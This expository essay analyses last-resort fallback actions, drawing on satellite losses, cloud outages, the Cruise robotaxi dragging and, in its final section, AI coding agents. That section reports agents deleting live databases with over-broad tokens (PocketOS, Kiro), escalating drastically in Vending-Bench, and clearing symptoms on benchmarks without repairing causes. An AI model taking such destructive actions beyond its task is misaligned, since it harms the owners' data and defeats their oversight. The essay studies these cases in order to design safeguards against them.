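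The board concluded that the thrusters probably did not push quite equally, so their corrections slowly made Lewis spin about the axis it could not measure. This was also the worst axis to spin about. A rigid object has three principal axes, and its moment of inertia, or resistance to being turned, differs between them. Rotation about the axis with the largest or the smallest moment is steady, but rotation about the intermediate one is not, as anyone can see by tossing a book into the air with a spin. If the moments are I₁ < I₂ < I₃ and the object turns about the intermediate axis at a rate ω, a small wobble grows in proportion to e^(kt), where

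k = ω √[(I₃ − I₂)(I₂ − I₁)/(I₁I₃)]

With moments in the invented ratio 2 : 3 : 4 and two revolutions a minute, the wobble doubles about every nine seconds.

On Lewis, the growing wobble reached the axes that the gyroscope did measure, and the thrusters fired more and more to correct it. To save fuel and prevent an accidental spin, the software was set to disable the thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds about any axis within 61.4 seconds. It disabled the first set and switched to the backup processor, which soon disabled the second set too. Without control, Lewis turned over by up to 90 degrees until its panels were nearly edge-on to the Sun.

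The tests could not have revealed the problem:

| Test before launch | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | About 144 hours, twice the required time | Unequal thrusters, any initial spin about the Sun-facing axis, and the low orbit where Lewis began its mission |
| Test with real hardware | 100 minutes | Unequal thrusters and the low orbit |

The simulation included nothing that could start the spin, so running it for longer would not have helped. Engineers had adapted it from an earlier satellite, TOMS, which measured rotation about all three axes and pointed a stable axis at the Sun. After the loss, a simulation with unequal thrusters closely reproduced what had happened in orbit. Engineers on a similar commercial satellite had noticed the problem during development and used several gyroscopes in its safe mode.

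Controllers also had a warning on 25 August, when they found Lewis pointing away from the Sun with 43 per cent of its battery charge gone. They restored safe mode, watched it work for four hours and then left the satellite unattended for about 12 hours, because the mission had only one crew to save money. When the crew returned, Lewis was turning about twice a minute and its battery was 72 per cent discharged. During their last contact, which lasted about five minutes, they sent three commands to slow the spin, but only the first worked, and the other two were wrongly addressed. The recovery on the previous day suggests that a crew on duty overnight might have saved the satellite.

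### Hitomi

The Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi was barely turning when it entered safe mode on 26 March 2016, but about half an hour later it was spinning so fast that it broke apart. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, traces the loss to a series of automatic responses that each made the situation worse.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which react quickly but drift, and corrected the drift with a star tracker, a camera that recognises stars. After each turn to a new target, the software restarted its estimate of the drift. The estimate was briefly much too high until data from the star tracker corrected it. That morning the star tracker dropped out just after the restart, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. In Japanese time, JAXA's reconstruction runs as follows:

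1. At about 4:10 a.m., the software wrongly concluded that the motionless satellite was rotating. It used heavy wheels inside the satellite to stop this rotation, which set Hitomi turning.
2. About four minutes later, the star tracker was working again. By then its readings differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree, and the software had instructions to reject such readings. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the error needed less than three minutes to grow that large.
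3. Over the next six hours, the wheels built up momentum. Magnetic coils should have removed it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but the software controlled them according to the wrong orientation.
4. Shortly after 10:04 a.m., the wheels reached their limit. Hitomi entered safe mode, which switched to a backup gyroscope, Sun sensor and computer and used thrusters for control.
5. The thrusters had wrong settings and accelerated the rotation. At about 10:37 a.m., the solar panels and other parts broke off.

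The switch to backup equipment should have removed the original error. At that moment, Hitomi was turning about once every 16 hours. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second, or 25 turns a minute.

The wrong thruster settings had been on board since 28 February. After launch, Hitomi had extended a long structure that carried some of its instruments, which changed its mass distribution. A contractor calculated new thruster settings with two programs meant for expert developers. The operator had to copy numbers from one program to the other and make the negative ones positive, but was doing this for the first time, without a manual, and left the minus signs in.

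JAXA gives a simplified example with four thrusters. To push in the negative direction about one axis, thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 units of time:

| Thruster | Correct time | Time with the wrong sign | Time after the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

To save fuel, the software subtracted the smallest of the four firing times from all of them. With correct settings, this removes pushes that cancel each other out. Here the smallest time was −100, so subtracting it added 100 to every value. Thrusters 1 and 3 fired instead and pushed in the positive direction. An attempt to slow a positive rotation therefore sped it up, which led to a stronger attempt.

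A simulator could have caught the mistake, but the contractor's staff did not test the new settings on it. One operator had asked another orally to run the simulation, without explaining that the thruster settings had changed. JAXA did not verify that anyone had run it.

Hitomi could also have entered safe mode hours earlier. It carried a Sun sensor, but the software relied only on its own estimate of the Sun's direction, which was wrong. The sensor was accurate across 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off centre, so the project team feared that using the sensor would trigger unnecessary safe modes and interrupt observations. If the Sun was near the centre of its range when the rotation began, an independent limit of 30 degrees would have triggered safe mode after about 1.4 hours.

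JAXA's analysis includes an example of such a design, using a sensor with a wider view. With that design, Hitomi would have gone into a milder safe mode that uses the wheels, and the switch to the backup computer would have cleared the wrong estimate before the thrusters were needed. Ground stations in Spain and Australia also received data from the satellite three times that morning. The data showed the wrong orientation, but controllers had planned those contacts only to measure the satellite's distance and did not check its condition.

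The evidence for the first six hours is strong because the satellite was still sending data. Nobody received data during the last half hour, so the account of that period relies on telescope observations of the fragments and on simulations of the satellite with the wrong settings, which also ended in a breakup.

### Sensors, settings and repeated action

Lewis had no gyroscope for the axis about which it began to spin, and Hitomi compared an estimate with itself, so neither satellite could detect that it was pointing the wrong way. But both were losing power, and monitoring the supply could have revealed the problem. JAXA now recommends that satellites without star tracker data use the Sun sensor or the power from the solar panels to check whether they are pointing the wrong way. Power is only a rough guide to orientation, but it does not depend on the gyroscopes.

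Like other fallbacks, safe mode runs so rarely that its untested parts are easy to overlook. Hitomi had the wrong thruster settings for 27 days without any sign of trouble because it did not need the thrusters for normal pointing. Testing safe mode in orbit carries some risk, but engineers can choose a time when the battery is full and people are watching.

It is less clear whether software should limit repeated actions. Hitomi's thrusters kept accelerating a rotation they were supposed to stop, so a limit might have kept the satellite in one piece. If they had stopped at one degree a second, for instance, the rotation would have been far below the speed at which the panels broke. But Lewis had a limit, and reaching it left the satellite without any control. A limit on firing time also stops large corrections whether they are working or making things worse. It would be better to check whether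 the rotation is slowing down. If it isn't, the software could switch to different thrusters or another sensor, provided it has a reliable measurement.

### How often safe mode works

Spacecraft often enter safe mode, and they nearly always recover. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) describe a database of 240 safe mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, about 11 each on average, beginning with Galileo, which launched in 1989. A spacecraft has to leave safe mode before it can enter it again, so at most one entry per spacecraft can have ended in its loss. At least 219 of the 240 entries, or 91 per cent, therefore ended in recovery, and the true share is probably higher because many of these missions continued for years.

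The risk of an interruption is substantial even on a short trip. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post that summarises an earlier analysis of the same data, gives a 60 per cent chance of entering safe mode within 200 days. If the risk stayed constant, a spacecraft would enter safe mode about once every 218 days. Cassini entered it only six times in its first 13 years, compared with about 22 times at that constant rate.

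Morgan attributes two of those six entries to operator errors, two to cosmic rays, one to a misaligned star sensor and one to an overly sensitive software setting. None resulted from a worn-out part. Cassini's safe modes, like Parker Solar Probe's, did not depend on identifying the cause.

These figures come from interplanetary missions, whereas Lewis and Hitomi orbited the Earth. Both also failed soon after launch, Lewis on its third day and Hitomi on its 38th, before engineers had finished checking them. A safe mode that has already worked several times on the same spacecraft is more trustworthy than one that has only passed a simulation.

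## When a last-resort action is worth taking

A space mission usually loses a few days of observations when its spacecraft enters safe mode unnecessarily. Other last-resort actions do harm even when they work as intended. Cutting off one city's electricity may save the rest of the grid, but it leaves that city without power. Such a cutoff is a drastic fallback action, one whose effects are large or hard to reverse and reach beyond the faulty part. If the alarm is false, a drastic action may do more damage than a real fault would have done, so designers have to decide how certain a system must be before it acts.

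### Weighing the costs

Suppose a monitor checks the online shop's order database once an hour for signs that a fault is corrupting it. The last resort is to close the shop and go back to the previous night's backup, which loses up to a day of orders. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, e the chance that the action averts it, L the loss averted, and D the expected cost of acting. The shop should act if

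p × e × L > D

If corruption would cost 50 times as much as restoring the backup, and the backup always solves the problem, then L = 50D and e = 1. The shop should act whenever p is above 1/50, or 2 per cent.

The monitor detects 99 per cent of cases of real corruption and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks on a healthy database. Corruption is present in one check in 100,000, or about once in eleven years. Ten million checks therefore include 100 real cases, of which the monitor detects 99, and produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are real, so p is about 1 per cent after an alarm. The expected benefit of acting is 0.01 × 50D = 0.5D, which is less than the cost, so the shop should stay open.

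Now a second monitor with the same error rates checks the database by a different method. It confirms 98 of the 99 real cases but only about ten of the 10,000 false alarms. After two alarms, p is 98/108, or about 91 per cent. The expected benefit rises to about 45D, so the shop should close.

This works only if the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's. If both monitors read the database through the same faulty cable, the cable can set off both alarms. The table shows what happens when some of the first monitor's false alarms have a cause that always triggers the second monitor too.

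| Share of false alarms with a common cause | p after both alarms | Expected benefit of acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 45D |
| 1% | 47% | 24D |
| 10% | 9% | 4.4D |
| 50% | 1.9% | 0.96D |
| All | 1% | 0.5D |

Detectors can have common-cause failures, just as servers can. If half the false alarms share a cause, the second alarm no longer justifies closing the shop. If they all do, the second alarm adds almost no evidence to the first.

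### When there is no time for a second check

A second check takes time, and the damage may happen before it finishes. But urgency doesn't make a weak alarm more reliable. With L = 50D, acting on the first alarm does more harm than good on average, even if there will never be a second alarm.

The answer changes if the possible loss is larger. With L = 200D, acting on the first alarm gains about 2D and costs D, so it is better than doing nothing. If the damage won't happen before the second monitor's result arrives, waiting for that result is better still, because the shop avoids acting on almost all the false alarms. The average net gain per alarm is then about 1.9D, compared with 1D for acting at once. Waiting stops being better only if about half of the real cases would do their damage before the second result arrives.

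These numbers are often guesses, because nobody can measure how often a danger occurs if it has never occurred. A company that could not survive the loss may also want to act at a lower probability than the average suggests. The rule is still useful because it shows which guess the decision depends on. It also shows that designers can lower D instead of raising p, for example by giving AI agents undo functions or delayed deletion so that their actions can be reversed.

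D is the easiest quantity to get wrong because it can depend on how many machines act at once and on exactly what has happened.

### Amazon's shipping speeds

Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began showing up-to-date shipping speeds beside its products. The supply chain database that held this information could not handle the website's traffic, so engineers gave each web server a cache of recent answers. According to Jacob Gabrielson of AWS, they also added a fallback in which a server would query the database directly if its cache failed.

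This worked for some months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and it locked up. The servers were all waiting for it, so the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses needed the same database, so they stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

The caches really had failed, so the alarm was correct. Without the fallback, the loss would have been small, because customers could still have shopped without seeing shipping speeds. The designers had also underestimated D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site has 500 web servers, each serving four pages a second with 25 products on each page. A server without a cache then sends the database 100 queries a second, one for each product. If the database can answer 10,000 queries a second, one server's fallback uses 1 per cent of its capacity, but all 500 together send five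 times what it can handle.

Gabrielson points out that a simulated cache failure would have revealed the problem only if it affected many machines. But the engineers already knew that the database couldn't carry the full traffic, which was why they had built the caches.

### Facebook's missing name servers

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance job disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. An engineer ran a command meant to assess the capacity of the company's internal network, but it took down all the network's connections (Facebook, 2021). A program that checks such commands should have stopped it, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

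The DNS servers that held Facebook's addresses were in smaller facilities outside the main data centres. They announced their location to the rest of the internet so that they could receive queries. If a DNS server could not reach the data centres, it withdrew this announcement, because the loss of contact suggested that its own connection was bad. When the internal network went down, all the DNS servers withdrew their announcements, so nobody could find them even though they still worked.

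Withdrawing makes sense when a broken cable cuts off one site. Users reach another site instead, so e is close to 1 and D is small. When every site loses contact with the data centres, there is no better site to send users to, so e is zero. A single site cannot distinguish these cases because it cannot detect whether the fault is at its own end.

The apps could not have worked without the data centres, so the withdrawal did not cause the outage, but it did make recovery harder. Many of the tools engineers normally used to investigate outages needed DNS, and the separate network for emergency access was down too. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook does not say how much time working DNS would have saved, so it is uncertain how much the withdrawal delayed recovery.

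### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over while she was still underneath it.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and Cruise (2024) included the firm's technical analysis in a public filing to California's utilities regulator. It gives this sequence:

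| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheels are turning unequally and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour |

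The software inferred where on the car the impact had occurred from the positions of nearby objects just before the collision. At that point, the laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, off to one side, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, yet it moved because its map mislabeled the lane's edge.

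Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The software was wrong about how the collision had happened, and the car carried out a prepared response based on that error. The car's left camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as a person's. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

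Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car reaches by pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that "minimal" is at best relative, because the term describes a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who may be under it, and that a short wait for remote staff is justified even if the car blocks traffic. In the crash he analyzes, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving.

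The decision rule supports him. Pulling over could prevent very little harm, since the car was already in the right lane. The harm it could cause depended on whether someone was under the car. If dragging a person does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. The software had no good basis for putting the chance that low, because the car had just hit an object that the software treated as a possible pedestrian.

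Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets may have influenced the design. The opposite choice also has a drawback, as Waymo's cars showed when they waited for staff during the San Francisco power cut. It is reasonable to require confirmation before a car moves after hitting someone, since it may not be able to see under itself, but not at a dark traffic light, where it can see whether the road ahead is clear.

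The sequence of events is well documented, but the interpretation comes largely from sources with a limited view. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on the company's data, and many passages in the public version of its report are blacked out. Koopman worked from the same material, and he advises readers to assume it shows Cruise in the best possible light.

### What has changed since the collision

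California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

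Rules on what an automated car should do after a collision already existed elsewhere. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically with a driver on board, requires a car to stop after a detectable collision, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. The Cruise car did stop, but only for a twentieth of a second. A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles goes further. As the French transport directorate DGITM (2022) summarises it, the car must be able to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre after an accident, and may resume operation only after a person on board or at a distance has confirmed this. Pulling over is itself a minimal-risk manoeuvre, so on this summary the Cruise car could have pulled over before anyone had to give that confirmation.

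California adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds instead of having to suspend the company. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the department may revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", which describes what the Cruise car did. It adds that the rules do not define "unreasonable".

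California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies that want to offer driverless rides to report how often their cars became immobilised. This information is useful after the 2025 power cut, but having to report it also gives companies a reason to keep their cars moving. Koopman thinks this kind of pressure may have shaped Cruise's design.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless cars. It requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case can cover more situations than a list of required manoeuvres, but someone still has to think of situations such as a pedestrian under the car. The drafters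 also became more careful about the word "minimal". One of their amendments in May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table.

### Graded steps

A system may have options between doing nothing and taking the most drastic action. Suppose the shop can also stop accepting orders for an hour while someone examines the database, which costs D/20 and averts 60 per cent of the loss. After one alarm, the expected benefit of pausing is 0.01 × 0.6 × 50D = 0.3D, six times the cost, so the shop should pause orders even though it should not yet go back to the backup.

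To decide whether to take a stronger step instead of a milder one, designers should compare the extra benefit with the extra cost:

p × (e₂ − e₁) × L > D₂ − D₁

After the second alarm, returning to the backup would prevent the other 40 per cent of the loss. That is worth about 18D and costs only 0.95D more than the pause.

Milder steps also have drawbacks. With hourly checks, the first monitor raises a false alarm about every six weeks, and each one would stop orders for an hour. Staff may start to ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off. Each step also adds an operating mode that engineers have to test, and going through the steps in order takes too long in a fast failure like the Iberian blackout.

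The system also has to determine which action is milder. Cruise's cars had five grades of response to malfunctions, from finishing the shift as normal to stopping quickly in the lane, and separate grades for collisions. The collision software assigned pulling over to less severe collisions and an emergency stop to worse ones, but with a person under the car, staying stopped was the milder action.

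### Independent confirmation

NASA's requirement that independent detections agree before a severe action follows directly from the rule, but each additional check can miss a real danger. Requiring two alarms lowers the share of dangers detected from 99 to 98 per cent if the detectors are as good as the shop's, but from 80 to 64 per cent if each detects only 80 per cent.

Adding a third detector helps if alarms from any two of the three are enough to confirm a danger. Detectors with 80 per cent sensitivity then confirm about 90 per cent of real dangers. If each has an independent false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, two or more give a false alarm together about three times in a million checks, compared with once in a million for a single pair. The improvement disappears if the three detectors share a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken model of the situation.

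A person can serve as the second check, but needs information that the software did not use or did not interpret correctly. If someone watching the Cruise car's left camera had seen the pedestrian's legs, they could have told the car not to move. A message reporting a side impact would only have repeated the software's mistake.

### Caps on automated action

A cap limits how many machines automation may take out of service before a person has to approve more. AWS chose this remedy after its October 2025 outage. The cap should depend on how many machines the service can spare. If the shop had 20 servers and needed 15 at its busiest, the health checker could remove at most five.

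Suppose the checker reports that ten of the 20 servers are dead. If the report is false, acting on it without a cap would take half the servers out of use and overload the rest. With a cap of five removals, 15 healthy servers would remain. If the report is true, however, the cap leaves five dead servers on the load balancer's list, and a third of the requests fail until someone raises the limit.

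That disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. If each server has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking in a given hour, ten will almost never break independently in the same hour. If all ten trigger alarms at once, a faulty checker or a shared cause is far more likely. Replacing the servers won't help if the checker is faulty or the cause is in the release they all run. So a large number of simultaneous alarms is often a reason to ask a person before replacing them.

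A central health checker can easily count the servers it has removed, but Amazon's web servers and Facebook's DNS sites each acted independently, and a site that has lost its network connection may not be able to find out how many others have withdrawn. One solution is to choose in advance which machines may take the last-resort action. Amazon could have let one web server in ten query the database directly while the others left out the shipping speed. Facebook could choose a few DNS sites that never withdraw. If one of those sites does lose its connection, some users will get outdated answers, but the company will not disappear from the internet.

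### Regular use

A fallback that has not run for a long time may no longer work. Suppose a defect appears in it once every five years on average and stays until someone tries the fallback. The fallback is then broken about 9 per cent of the time if it is tested once a year, and less than 1 per cent if it is tested once a month. The possibility that it is broken reduces e, the chance that the action will help when the system needs it.

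Facebook regularly runs "storm" drills, in which engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped them restart after the 2021 outage. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the services again. The engineers increased the load gradually, and no further large failure occurred. But they had never practised losing the entire internal network, so they had not seen what the DNS servers would do in that case.

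Drills take up staff time and can cause outages. Running the fallback continuously, as Gabrielson recommends when a fallback is essential, exposes defects sooner than drills do but means paying for two working systems. For example, a service might get an answer from both mechanisms for every request and randomly choose which answer to use.

### Should there be a fallback at all?

Gabrielson argues that a fallback is almost never worth using in services like Amazon's. In his view, it improves the odds of avoiding a complete failure but doesn't guarantee it, and engineers usually gain more by making the normal mechanism more reliable. A fallback can also add load when the system is least able to handle it. Even writing detailed error messages, which is harmless when errors are rare, can overload a disk when thousands occur at once.

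He illustrates this with a program that asks its computer for memory and doesn't get any. The programmer could add a fallback that uses slower storage. But the whole computer is probably short of memory, so the customer would have a slow program on a slow computer, and other programs might be competing for the same storage. It is often better to let the program crash. A program that must not crash can reserve all the memory it needs when it starts.

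Amazon has other ways to avoid fallbacks. A service can return an error and let the program that called it try again. It can also deliver information before anyone needs it. AWS sends login credentials to its virtual servers in advance, and they remain valid for many hours, so a short interruption in deliveries has no effect.

These alternatives work because a web service can usually refuse a request without doing further harm. A physical system often has no such option. For instance, a robotaxi that has hit someone must either move or stay where it is, and both may be dangerous. Gabrielson accepts this for the physical world, and in his example an airport still needs whiteboards as a fallback.

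The disagreement is therefore mostly about L, the loss without a fallback. When Amazon's caches failed, a site with no fallback would have lost only a line of text on a product page, which could not justify any risk to the whole site. A spacecraft that has lost its orientation may lose the entire mission if it does nothing, and safe mode has a good record. Gabrielson's evidence is also one-sided, since he describes in detail a fallback that failed but does not count those that worked.

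Part of his advice still applies to physical systems. A hospital can run on its standby generator for an hour every month to build a record of how reliably it works. Some devices work only once, such as the explosive bolts that separate rocket stages. Engineers can fire other bolts from the same batch, but they have to assume that the ones on the rocket are just as good.

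## AI agents that improvise drastic repairs

Designers can weigh, test and limit a last-resort action that they choose in advance. But an AI agent can improvise one during an incident, using any commands its credentials allow, and carry it out before anyone has read it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database this way after hitting a credential problem.

### From an obstacle to a deletion

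Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent to try out a new checkout page on a test copy of the shop. Five steps later, the real orders are gone:

1. Obstacle: the test database rejects the agent's password.
2. Guess: the error message fits several causes, such as an expired password, a wrong settings file or a damaged database. The agent assumes damage and doesn't check.
3. Choice of action: it decides to delete the database and create a new one.
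4. Permission: in a settings file it finds a key that can delete databases, in the live shop as well as the test copy.
5. Execution: the command names the live database by mistake, and the hosting service obeys at once.

The broad action is attractive because it can work even if the agent doesn't know the cause. If there are four equally likely causes, a new password might fix one of them, while deleting the database and creating a new one might fix three. Deletion is the better choice if the only test is whether the error message disappears. It is far worse under the decision rule for last-resort actions, because it destroys every order in the database. But the instruction to get the checkout page working includes only the benefit.

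Agents often clear a symptom without knowing its cause. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a live cluster of servers with a fault in it and asked them first to diagnose the fault and then to repair it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still worked in 22 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the agent and the model. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes it kept trying fixes until one helped. Every agent tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly it found. When a disk returned read errors, two of the agents blamed the application's code in all their runs, and neither tested the disk.

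Some tests reward agents for clearing a symptom without fixing its cause. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that just keeps restarting parts of the system can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, because the restarts clear the alert and leave the defect in place. A restart usually does little lasting harm, but the same approach is dangerous when clearing the symptom means deleting something.

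Agents also tend not to check what is already there. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "clean-slate" bias. In one task, an agent had to buy certain items from a simulated shop, but the basket already contained a banana. The agent added the items and paid for everything, including the banana. An agent that assumes a storage volume holds only test data makes the same mistake, with worse consequences.

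Deleting and recreating is also a normal part of cloud work. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, asked four simple agents to change the type of a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure. This requires saving a copy of the machine, destroying the original and building a new one from the copy. Three agents had to do these steps themselves and failed at saving the copy. The fourth changed one line in a configuration file, and a standard tool destroyed and rebuilt the machine. An agent can therefore destroy a machine without writing the word "delete". The agents used models of the GPT-4 generation, so the failure rates are out of date, but the steps and their order are the same for any agent.

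### PocketOS

According to an account published by the founder of PocketOS, a software company, a coding agent found in April 2026 that its login details were not the ones the system expected. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token (a password for programs) with far wider permissions than the task required. The volume held the company's live data, and the hosting company kept the backups with the volume, so one command removed both.

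PocketOS later got its data back. The host has since introduced delayed deletion, which keeps a deleted volume recoverable for 48 hours.

The account of events up to the deletion comes from the founder. He or she is well placed to know what the agent did, but also has a reason to emphasize the faults of the agent and the host over the company's own decision to leave such a token within the agent's reach. The host's new rule is easier to confirm because other customers use the same service.

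After the deletion, the agent wrote a "confession", which is poor evidence of why it acted. A language model explaining an earlier action produces text that fits the conversation so far, which by then includes the deletion and an upset user. Someone who had only read the log could have written much the same explanation. The model may name a rule it broke, but this doesn't show that the rule affected its choice of command. The commands, their times and the files the agent had read beforehand are better evidence, and they are enough to decide what to change.

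A token with narrower permissions could not have deleted the volume, a delay would have let someone cancel the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made the data easy to restore. Any one of these safeguards would have worked regardless of why the agent made its guess.

### Kiro

The cause of the other well-known case, a December 2025 incident at AWS involving Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro, is disputed. Anonymous sources say that engineers let Kiro make changes and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment (the servers, settings and data a program runs on). Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which would make the incident a human mistake that could have happened with any tool.

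The two accounts may both be true. Someone's excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and Kiro, if the sources are right, chose to carry it out. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, as Amazon's account implies, but may be less likely to start fixing a small problem by deleting the whole environment.

Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to blame the settings, while outsiders cannot check what the anonymous sources saw or why they spoke. A log of Kiro's actions, along with its instructions and permissions, could settle the dispute. Tighter access controls are the right response on either account, so the dispute matters less to a designer than it seems to.

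### Escalation in two tests from 2025

In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, language models run a vending-machine business for months of simulated time. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and found nothing to put in the machine. It concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it, although waiting for the delivery would have solved the problem. The simulation had no way to close a business and kept charging a daily fee of $2, which the model tried to report to the FBI as a crime.

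Butter-Bench, another Andon Labs test from 2025, put language models in control of a robot vacuum cleaner that had to carry out small errands in an office. In one run, the robot could not dock with its charger as its battery ran down, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of increasingly theatrical text about an emergency, none of which helped the robot dock. The model kept producing output after it had run out of useful actions, but the text is weak evidence of panic, just as the PocketOS agent's confession is weak evidence of remorse. The model did no damage because the robot could do little besides drive around.

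Newer models have done better in both settings. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote in capital letters when the testers gave it a similar charging problem, but it did not break down in the same way. On later versions of the vending test, leading models kept the business going for a simulated year and made a profit. The two breakdowns were single runs of older models, so they are weak evidence of how often such breakdowns happen today. They still show how a wrong belief about the situation can lead to increasingly drastic steps when a simple check would have corrected it.

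### Sixty faults in ninety minutes

Recent tests measure repair by agents more systematically. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a running web application with simulated customers. In the first hour of each run, a program introduces about 60 faults at an increasing rate. It introduces no new ones in the next half hour. On average, about six faults are active at a time, with a maximum of 11. The program removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. Every two minutes, the agent receives a list of all alerts so far and has 110 seconds to investigate, report and act.

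For each fault, an agent can earn credit in three stages: linking an alert to the fault, naming the responsible part and what is wrong with it, and repairing it in time. Each stage counts for a third and requires the one before it. If a, b and c are 1 for success and 0 for failure at these stages, the score is the average over all faults of

100 × (a + ab + abc)/3

The score drops by half if the agent attempts an operation that the rules forbid. Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. The best, Keep-agent, scored 41.3 out of 100. It linked alerts to 77.5 per cent of the faults, which earned about 26 points, and nearly all the rest came from naming the cause. It repaired only 1.7 per cent of the faults. The highest repair rate, 2.4 per cent, came from a fixed table of rules without any AI, much like the online shop's contingency plan. The table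 came second overall with 33.5.

By comparison, the best repair rate in SREGym was 78.5 per cent, but the two scores measure different things:

| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| What the score counts | Runs in which the agent repaired the fault | Credit for linking, locating and repairing each fault |
| Active faults | Mostly one | About six on average |
| How the agent finds out | It receives a problem to solve | It has to recognise incidents in a list of alerts |
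| Time available | Up to 30 minutes | Four to twelve minutes per fault |
| Best score | 78.5% | 41.3 out of 100 |
| Best repair rate | 78.5% | 2.4% |

The last row is the fairer comparison, and the gap there is much wider than the headline scores suggest. Part of the gap comes from the models, because an agent called Stratus reached 78.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Tian and colleagues chose two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. But with Kimi K2.5, Stratus still repaired 40 per cent of the faults in SREGym, whereas no method using that model repaired more than 2.3 per cent in SRE-Marathon. The agent programs differed too, so the comparison is rough, but a weaker model cannot explain most of the gap.

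Workload and time probably explain more of it. Tian and colleagues also ran one of the agents, ReAct, in short tests where the faults stayed until the end. It repaired 50 per cent of the faults when there were five, 18 per cent when there were ten, and 0.6 per cent in the full test. The short tests differed in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of faults.

SREGym's 78.5 per cent comes from runs without unrelated disturbances. When the testers added some, such as a server that briefly restarts, the figure fell to 61.1 per cent. Of the 90 problems, 13 involve kinds of failure that earlier tests lacked, including metastable overloads and hardware faults. Stratus repaired 59 per cent of these without disturbances and 31 per cent with them. In the metastable problems, no agent identified both conditions that together kept the overload going.

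### Wrong targets and wrong remedies

SRE-Marathon also measures intervention risk, the share of an agent's actions that either touch something outside the part of the system affected by the fault or break an explicit ban. It ranged from zero for several methods to 0.349, about one action in three, for ReAct with GPT-5.6 Luna. Keep-agent had a risk of 0.014 with one model and zero with the other, so an agent can score comparatively well while taking few or no such actions.

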